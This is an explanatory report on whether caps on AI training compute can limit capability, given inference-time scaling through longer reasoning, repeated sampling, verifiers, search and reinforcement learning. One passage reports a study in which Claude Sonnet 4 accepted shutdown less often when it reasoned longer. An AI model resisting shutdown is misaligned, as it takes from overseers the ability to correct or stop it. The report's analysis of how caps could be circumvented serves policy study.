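# Inference-time computation and the limits of caps on AI training

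## What a training cap limits and what it leaves open

A training cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to keep AI systems below some level of capability, and they limit training computation because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But a model also uses computation each time someone runs it, and users can often get a better answer by having it use more. Whether a training cap keeps capability below the intended level therefore depends on how far extra computation during use can make up for the limit on training.

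### Training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs the function over an enormous amount of text, compares the predicted token at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Most of this happens in *pre-training*, on broad data. *Post-training* then adjusts the same parameters further, for instance with worked examples or through reinforcement learning, which makes answers similar to high-scoring ones more likely. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Running the trained model on new input is called *inference*. The model generates one token, the computer appends it to the text so far, and the model runs again to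 generate the next.

A training cap limits the total computation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in floating-point form (the computer's version of scientific notation). FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a system. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares total computation to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

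Two rules of thumb connect these quantities:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

The 2 is there because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. Both rules leave out some work, notably comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long texts.

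The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The training rule also uses only the active parameters for these models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

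A smaller model with 50 billion parameters, all active, would use up a training budget of 10^24 FLOP on about 3.3 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes 10^11 FLOP, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes 10^14. Ten billion such answers would use as much computation as the training did. Large providers do reach roughly that volume, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that inference can use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than training once a system serves hundreds of millions of people. But even a single answer that used ten thousand times the normal computation would take only 10^18 FLOP, one millionth of the training total.

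### Caps and reporting thresholds

No general training cap is in force anywhere as of October 2026. Legislators have so far set *reporting thresholds* instead. A developer that uses more training compute than the threshold takes on certain duties but may still build the model.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed training-compute threshold. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been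 able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can therefore keep a particular model off the European market, but it has no rule that makes a model unlawful solely because of the size of its training run.

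American thresholds have met more setbacks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, with the same 10^26 threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for fine-tuning. A reader pointed this out in a comment on a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that proposes far lower limits.

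Two training caps set at the same number can limit different things, because there is no agreed standard for which computation counts. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU counts all computation that enhances the model before release, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

A reporting threshold can also tolerate some error. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and Article 51 provides for models that the filter misses by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above. The threshold can become outdated, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed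 to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. An outdated threshold results in too much paperwork or too little. A cap is harder to get right because it is meant to prevent anyone from having the forbidden capability, and a later inspection cannot undo a failure to do so.

Training caps limit computation, even though the worry is about capability, mainly because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins. The estimate comes from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and developers need it anyway to reserve chips. Capability can be measured only by testing a model that already exists. Those tests are hard to standardise, and they can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. Computation is also a simple quantity that an outsider can check against chips and billing records. However, it is only a rough proxy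 for capability. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but practical abilities improve less regularly, and better data or algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute.

### The cap that MIRI proposes

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows what an actual cap might look like. MIRI holds that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and it wants a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building one. The draft has three limits:

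- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance and hand over its code, with supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run on site, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause.

The technical body could exempt activities that it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and could change the numbers.

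Training is defined broadly. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or self-play. The total uses whichever is higher, the number of operations as performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so a developer cannot shrink it by switching number formats. Running a finished model falls outside this definition, however long it runs, because it does not change the parameters. A later section covers MIRI's separate treatment of inference.

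The draft treaty limits post-training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the parameters for anyone to download. The drafters concede that nobody can now prevent the use of those models, but they think it feasible to prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

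MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligence would need, and calls the main limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that this amount is too little to build one. That is somewhat below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24). The EU's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's limit, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had crossed it by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

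MIRI gives two reasons for setting the cap so low. First, it wants to be cautious because the best current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Second, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI uses an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of about three each year, and suspects that the recent pace is much faster. The treaty might take one or two years to come into effect. Even at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes between 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

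A lower cap is harder to enforce because small training runs are harder to find. MIRI's draft agreement would bring every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI admits that clusters this small probably can't be detected reliably, and counts on the two years needed to reach 10^24 FLOP to deter or expose a cheat. In the version they published in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

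### The argument that a cap is not enough

There is a five-step argument that a cap of this kind would fail even if everyone obeyed it.

1. A training cap holds capability down only if nobody can improve a model under the cap by much after training.
2. Extra inference compute improves models.
3. The improvement can reach the level that the cap was meant to forbid.
4. Somebody can afford the computation that this takes.
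5. So a training cap alone does not hold capability below that level.

The best-known version comes from Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord was writing about reporting thresholds like the EU's, but his example also applies directly to a training cap. A developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, below every legal threshold at the time, and later runs it with ten thousand times the usual inference compute. The model might then perform like one that took 10^27 FLOP to train. That figure depends on how inference compute converts to training compute, which needs separate examination. If the figure is even roughly right, the gain is much larger than the margin MIRI built into its cap.

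*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the gains from existing post-training enhancements are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute. This figure covers more than inference, since it includes fine-tuning as well as better prompting. A limit on post-training would restrict fine-tuning but not prompting. The article also notes that a developer could get an equally capable system with less training compute by moving spending from training to inference, and that users can do something similar on their own, for instance by submitting a prompt many times and keeping the best result.

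Most of the disagreement is about step three. Ord himself says the main obstacle is that many techniques for using extra inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which more compute doesn't help, and raising the plateau takes researchers time. A model of GPT-4's generation, given 100,000 times its normal inference compute, might waste most of it. But Ord also thought the plateaus were rising quickly. His evidence was that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest such model.

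Step three also depends on which level of capability the cap was meant to forbid. MIRI distinguishes between a cap meant to prevent superintelligence and one meant to keep AI from advancing at all beyond the best models made before the agreement. The second aim is much easier to defeat, because those models remain in use and people can give them more inference compute too. Nobody would have to start from a 10^24 FLOP model. To defeat the first aim, the argument needs the stronger claim that inference can bring some permitted model to superintelligence. Ignorance about where that level lies hampers critics of a cap as much as its designers.

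The fourth step depends on how many answers somebody wants. Using ten thousand times the computation on every query would multiply a provider's running costs by ten thousand. But Ord points out that someone with a single question could let a model generate trillions of tokens, as many as it saw in pre-training, before the total bill changed appreciably. The first people to get around a cap this way would therefore probably be those with a few problems that matter a great deal to them, more likely a weapons programme or an AI laboratory than a chatbot company.

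The conclusion concerns a training cap on its own, whereas MIRI's draft combines a cap with restrictions on algorithm research and monitoring of chips. An obvious fix is to count inference compute along with training compute. Ord doubts that this would be simple, because the existing thresholds separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and whether a model exceeded the new threshold would depend on how people used it.

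## How longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search improve a fixed model

A trained model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. To use more computation on one question, a user has to make the model generate more tokens, and there are three main ways to do this. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can answer the same question many times, so that someone can pick the best result. Or a program can search, by scoring partial answers and having the model extend the promising ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls all three methods test-time scaling, which it defines by the model's parameters staying frozen. Because the parameters don't change, a cap on training doesn't cover these methods.

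### One long chain of reasoning

A model asked to multiply two four-digit numbers and answer straight away must do all the work in the few passes that generate the product's digits. If it first writes out the partial products, it can read them as it generates later tokens and only has to add them up. Longer reasoning also uses more computation, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning taking about 100 times as much as a 100-token answer.

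Most models do some of this if the prompt asks them to go step by step. Developers train *reasoning models* to do it at length, and they also check earlier steps and abandon approaches that fail. *s1* (2025) measured how accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, its model solved 57% of the problems when it used about 7,320 tokens on each. Accuracy eventually stopped rising under every method that *s1* compared. Some methods levelled off, while others broke down because the length of the reasoning became hard to control or because the text outgrew the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

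Long reasoning is also slow because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas separate attempts at a question can run at the same time on different chips. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this parallel sampling the most common form of test-time scaling. It distinguishes parallel sampling from sequential methods, which refine an answer in rounds, and from internal methods, in which the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the task's difficulty.

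### Many independent attempts

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a different answer each time. Say that each attempt at some problem has a probability p of being right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is:

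1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The 63% comes up twice because the chance of at least one success is about 63% whenever the number of attempts equals 1/p. Three times as many attempts raise it to about 95%. So if a model shows an ability once in ten thousand attempts, someone who can pay for tens of thousands of attempts can probably still get it to appear. More attempts don't help if p is zero.

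The formula holds for a single problem, but it gives wrong results when applied to a model's average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), because some problems are harder for the model than others. Suppose a model solves half the problems on 2% of its attempts and never solves the other half. Its average score is 1%, but it will never solve more than half the problems, however many attempts it makes. Researchers therefore measure the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, which they call *coverage* or pass@k.

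In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models on the first four, and 250 per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite. Coverage rose on all five. The share of software problems solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming, Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

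In many of these experiments, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points to coverage. Coverage grew much more slowly than the formula predicts for any single problem, probably because the problems vary in difficulty, so that the first few attempts solve the easy ones and each further tenfold increase solves harder ones. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with an equation in which the logarithm of coverage follows a power of k. The equation fitted most tasks well but some poorly, notably the formal proofs. They also found that, to get from one given level of coverage to another, models in the same family had to multiply their attempts by about the same factor.

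Repeated sampling failed completely in only one case. None of the eight Pythia models, an older open family with up to 12 billion parameters, solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. But on the harder set of word problems, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57%. That figure probably overstates the model's ability, since the experiment checked only the final answer, and many of the answers are small whole numbers, which are much easier to guess by luck than a working program.

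Pass@k has since become a common way to measure what a model can do at all, but there is still no general law relating inference compute to performance. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives two reasons. The methods steer the model in different ways, and the gains depend on the difficulty of the problem, the accuracy of the feedback and the sampling settings. Designers of a training cap therefore have no formula for predicting what a permitted model would do with 10,000 times its usual inference compute.

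### Recognising a right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives the right answer, but a user also has to identify that answer. When Brown and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on the harder word problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried three ways of picking one answer without knowing the solution: the most common answer, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The right answers mostly rested on sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to right answers on the easier word problems, and over 90% were valid.

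The gains from voting level off because voting can only select the answer the model already gives most often. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, more attempts only make it more certain that the wrong answer wins.

Extra attempts help much more with an *answer checker*, which the literature calls a verifier. The best kind is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step is valid. Software tests are weaker because they compare a program's results with the expected ones on only a few inputs, so they can pass a program that fails on others.

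Even a small error rate matters if right answers are rare. Take p = 1% and a checker that accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 99 pass too. About half of what the checker accepts is wrong. In general, if f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

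The share of accepted answers that are wrong doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Drawing a million samples produces more accepted answers, but half of them are still wrong. If the chance that an attempt is correct falls to 0.01% and the checker stays the same, 99% of accepted answers are wrong, so harder problems need better checkers. Running the same checker again doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

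Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how often repeated sampling produces programs that pass their tests but are wrong. They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers later wrote much more thorough tests. They generated at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran those on the thorough ones. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that passed only the original tests. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. For several weak models, the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o,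 OpenAI's leading general model at the time, so no amount of sampling against those tests could have closed the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a hidden bug does damage. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they show, even if computation was free. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving hard tasks on which a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts. Results varied between models. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs among those that passed grew slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm.

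These limits come from the checker, and people can improve checkers. Much of the effect in the experiment came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. An organisation with a few important problems could pay for better tests or have experts read the accepted answers. The study still undermines the idea that a user with any weak model and any test suite can match a strong model by paying for more computation. The finding also matters for training, because developers use the same kind of checker to select the solutions that reasoning models learn from.

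### Search over partial answers

Repeated sampling wastes a lot of computation, since an attempt that goes wrong at the second step still runs to the end. Search stops such attempts early. A simple version works like this:

1. The model generates several possible first steps.
2. A scorer estimates how promising each of them is.
3. The program keeps the best few and drops the rest.
4. The model generates several continuations of each, and the program returns to scoring until it has complete answers.

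The scorer can be a second model, the same model with a different prompt, or for some tasks an ordinary program.

Scoring each step can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 times, so finding a correct answer by sampling whole attempts takes some 10,000 steps on average. With a scorer that checks each step and never errs, the model needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. If the scorer instead lets through 10% of wrong steps, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time. That is still far better than one in 1,000, but raising it further requires a better scorer rather than more candidates.

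Search has worked best in board games, where the rules define every legal move and the final position determines who has won. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained with the help of search. Text is harder because the possible next steps are endless and it is often hard to judge an unfinished argument. The methods also overlap, as Stroebl and colleagues point out. A reasoning model that tries an approach, drops it and returns to an earlier point is doing a kind of search within a single chain of reasoning.

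### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to show this. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer about the version with mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt had five distractions. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable, and sometimes improved on the version with code.

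The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. The models kept returning to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt. Familiar wording also misled them. If a question looked like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, models often began the standard calculation even though the question was only how many rooms there were. In another task, predicting students' grades from their habits, several models gave less weight to hours of study, which predict grades well, and more to sleep and stress when they reasoned longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

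Longer reasoning may not have caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues let each model reason freely, collected five answers per question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. There, a model may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. In the other set-up, they told the model how much to reason. The decline was often weaker, and on logic puzzles Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered. Accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

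These findings do little to protect a training cap. The tasks are easy questions with traps in them, and a user who wants the most from a model can choose how long it reasons and discard what does not work. The findings are more of a problem for safety testing. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it minded being shut down, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's share rose slightly. A test at one reasoning length may miss behaviour at another, and *The Inference Gap* finds the same gap in current rules for AI.

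### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Sampling and search can only find outputs that a model has some real chance of producing, and that chance depends on its training. Pre-training produces a *base model*, which developers commonly turn into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores several attempts at each problem by checking their final answers. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives the model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach.

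If RLVR only makes existing ability easier to reach, a base model below the training cap already has the abilities of the reasoning model built from it, and someone with a good checker could elicit them by repeated sampling. A limit on post-training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would then increase the computation needed to use those abilities without removing them. If RLVR adds ability, the same limit would also keep models from gaining that ability.

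Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models used for mathematics had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

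A made-up example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the old model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the new model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level word problems that the models could solve, and the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems. For only two problems, they also measured how probable the base model rated the RLVR model's answers, and these resembled the answers the base model was already most likely to give. Only distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's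 outputs, clearly raised coverage.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sampled from base models without any RLVR, favouring complete answers to which the model already assigned high probability. This used extra inference compute but no further training or checker. Its single-attempt results roughly matched those of a leading RLVR method, and sometimes beat them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that RLVR changed which outputs they produce but not how they represent arithmetic errors. The report on a newer model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), notes that base models from Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron families can solve difficult tasks, though successful attempts are rare.

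Several replies criticize the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that coverage can fall because RLVR keeps training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically uses about eight attempts per problem in training. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem cannot raise its coverage, but it can narrow the range of answers and so lower coverage on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through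 the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut coverage at 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. Total coverage could therefore fall even when training has produced real gains.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gains and found that RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some problems would therefore switch between unsolved and solved if the same model were tested again. In another experiment, which provides stronger evidence, they trained only on problems with no observed success, and coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the base model.

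*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how new abilities could arise from old ones. RLVR makes a model more reliable at simple steps, and the model can then complete long combinations of them it never completed before. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. A user who made 1,000 attempts before this training would almost certainly not have seen the model succeed, though one could say it already had the ability because it could sometimes do each step.

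This example also shows why the dispute, as people usually put it, is hard to settle. A model that samples at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle the base model can produce everything, as both Brown and Yue acknowledge. It is more useful to compare how many attempts an ability takes before and after training, and the answer seems to vary with the task. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some common in its data and some rare, then applied reinforcement learning. More practice on the common digits reduced coverage. Practice on the rare ones raised it at first, until the network began to forget the common ones. They find a similar trade-off in language models. In mathematics, where base models are already strong, forgetting can hide gains on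 hard problems. The gains are visible in unfamiliar areas, where there is less to forget.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similar compromise, that RLVR mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The review also reports an objection from the team behind ProRL, a method for longer training runs, that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. The objection has some force, because Yue and colleagues used smaller models and shorter runs than the leading companies do.

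For a training cap, the safest assumption is that a permitted base model can do much more than its first answers suggest, at least on short problems with checkable answers. On long tasks, the chance of success per attempt can be so low that repeated sampling is hopeless, and further training may be what turns a theoretical ability into one people can use. Training can also destroy rare abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems most at risk are those the base model solves only through repeated sampling, so a developer who wants to know what a model can do should test the base version too.

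### Which tasks gain the most

According to Ord, extra inference compute helps most where someone can verify the solution objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming. As a rule of thumb, he adds, it also helps with tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning and tasks that take people a long time. A user can apply 1,000 times the normal amount to one deep problem and nothing extra to questions that need only intuition. The next section covers measurements of how much training this replaces.

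When a checker can pick out correct answers, even rare successes are usable, so increasing coverage (the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct) improves results. Extra computation helps with tasks that have many steps because the model can take notes, correct mistakes and try again. It doesn't help with a question of fact, such as the date of a battle, if the model never learned the answer.

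Some tasks that take people a long time have no good checker. A legal strategy or business plan may take months to produce, and there is no quick way to tell a good one from a bad one. The largest gains should come on tasks that take people a long time and do have a good checker, such as formal proofs and much software work. These include finding security holes, since an attack on a test machine either works or fails. In weapon design, the decisive check may be a physical experiment, and laboratory time would then run out long before computation did. AI research lies in between, because a program can score a new training method automatically, but only after using the method to train a model, and a cap would limit that training run too.

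## How much training extra inference can replace, and at what cost

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 70% on a test, and a model trained with a tenth as much compute gets the same score by writing 15 times as many tokens. Here, 15 times more inference replaces ten times more training, and that ratio is the *exchange rate* between the two.

To measure how much training extra inference can replace, researchers test models of several sizes with several amounts of inference. They plot training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, then join the points that have the same score to form a curve of equal capability. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the slope of the curve gives the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

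These curves usually look like an L with a rounded corner. Near the corner, a model can make up for less training with more inference. Further up, the curve becomes vertical, because below some amount of training no amount of inference reaches the score. To the right, it becomes horizontal, because even a very well-trained model must do some inference. The threat to a training cap depends on both the slope and the length of the sloping part. Extra inference that replaces training efficiently, but only up to a factor of ten, would do little to weaken a cap with a wide safety margin.

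### A first measurement in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Hex gets harder as the board grows, and an existing program plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed standard to measure against.

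Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead with a tree search. He saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training and rated their strength by having them play some 700 million games. In training, every search covered 64 positions. In the final tests on the 9×9 board, he varied the search size from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player use about 15 times less compute at test time and stay equally strong, until the search was down to a single position.

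Jones was surprised that training and inference compute could replace each other so easily, because searching for one move uses so little compared with a training run. His explanation is that a search only has to improve one move, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate changes with the level of play, even within this one game with simple rules. Among weak players, about 40 times more search replaced 10 times more training. Among strong players, 13 times more search replaced 40 times more training. Close to perfect play, extra search could no longer replace training. Jones's largest training runs used only about 10^17 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the cap in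 MIRI's draft treaty.

### Estimates for language models

For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson worked mostly from results that others had published. They estimated how far inference could replace training for models of the GPT-4 generation:

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
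| Tasks with cheap checking, where failed attempts do no harm | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They exclude tasks that need particular facts or very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

The last row rests mainly on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming that generates many candidate programs. More attempts keep helping if the system may submit all of them, but performance levels off if it may submit only ten, because it then has to choose. With ten submissions, Villalobos and Atkinson found that about 28 times more inference could replace ten times more training, and that further inference replaced no more. They have little confidence in the much larger figure for unlimited submissions, because they got it by extending the curve over twice the range of the data, and because results on mathematics levelled off even with unlimited attempts.

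Users can combine several methods, but the gains rarely add up in full because many methods work the same way. Repeated sampling and tree search, for example, both query the model many times. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to replace at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute unless answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives a similar limit, often a few orders of magnitude.

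Some methods in the study work only in the opposite direction, using extra training to reduce the computation needed for each answer. A developer can train a small model on much more data than usual, or remove parameters from a finished model and train it again. Companies that serve millions of people have good reason to do this, so their public models probably use little inference per answer and have room for more.

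### Easy and hard questions

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small Google model, PaLM 2-S*, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. Both models attempted 500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The larger model answered each problem once, while the smaller one either revised its answer repeatedly or ran a search guided by a second model that scored each step.

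To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for training and use together. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both learn from the same amount of text, the smaller one can multiply its inference by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / inference tokens)

The first M appears because each token takes 1/M as much compute on the smaller model. The rest is the training compute saved, spread over all the answers the smaller model will ever give. The 3 is the ratio of two rule-of-thumb figures, 6 FLOP per parameter per token in training and 2 in inference. The allowance therefore shrinks as people use the model more. With M = 14, the smaller model could use about 258 times its normal inference if users generate 0.16 tokens for each training token. The factor falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens and to 16 at 22 tokens.

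Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium problems, extra inference usually beat the larger model, particularly when the expected use was light. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more training worked better. They conclude that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

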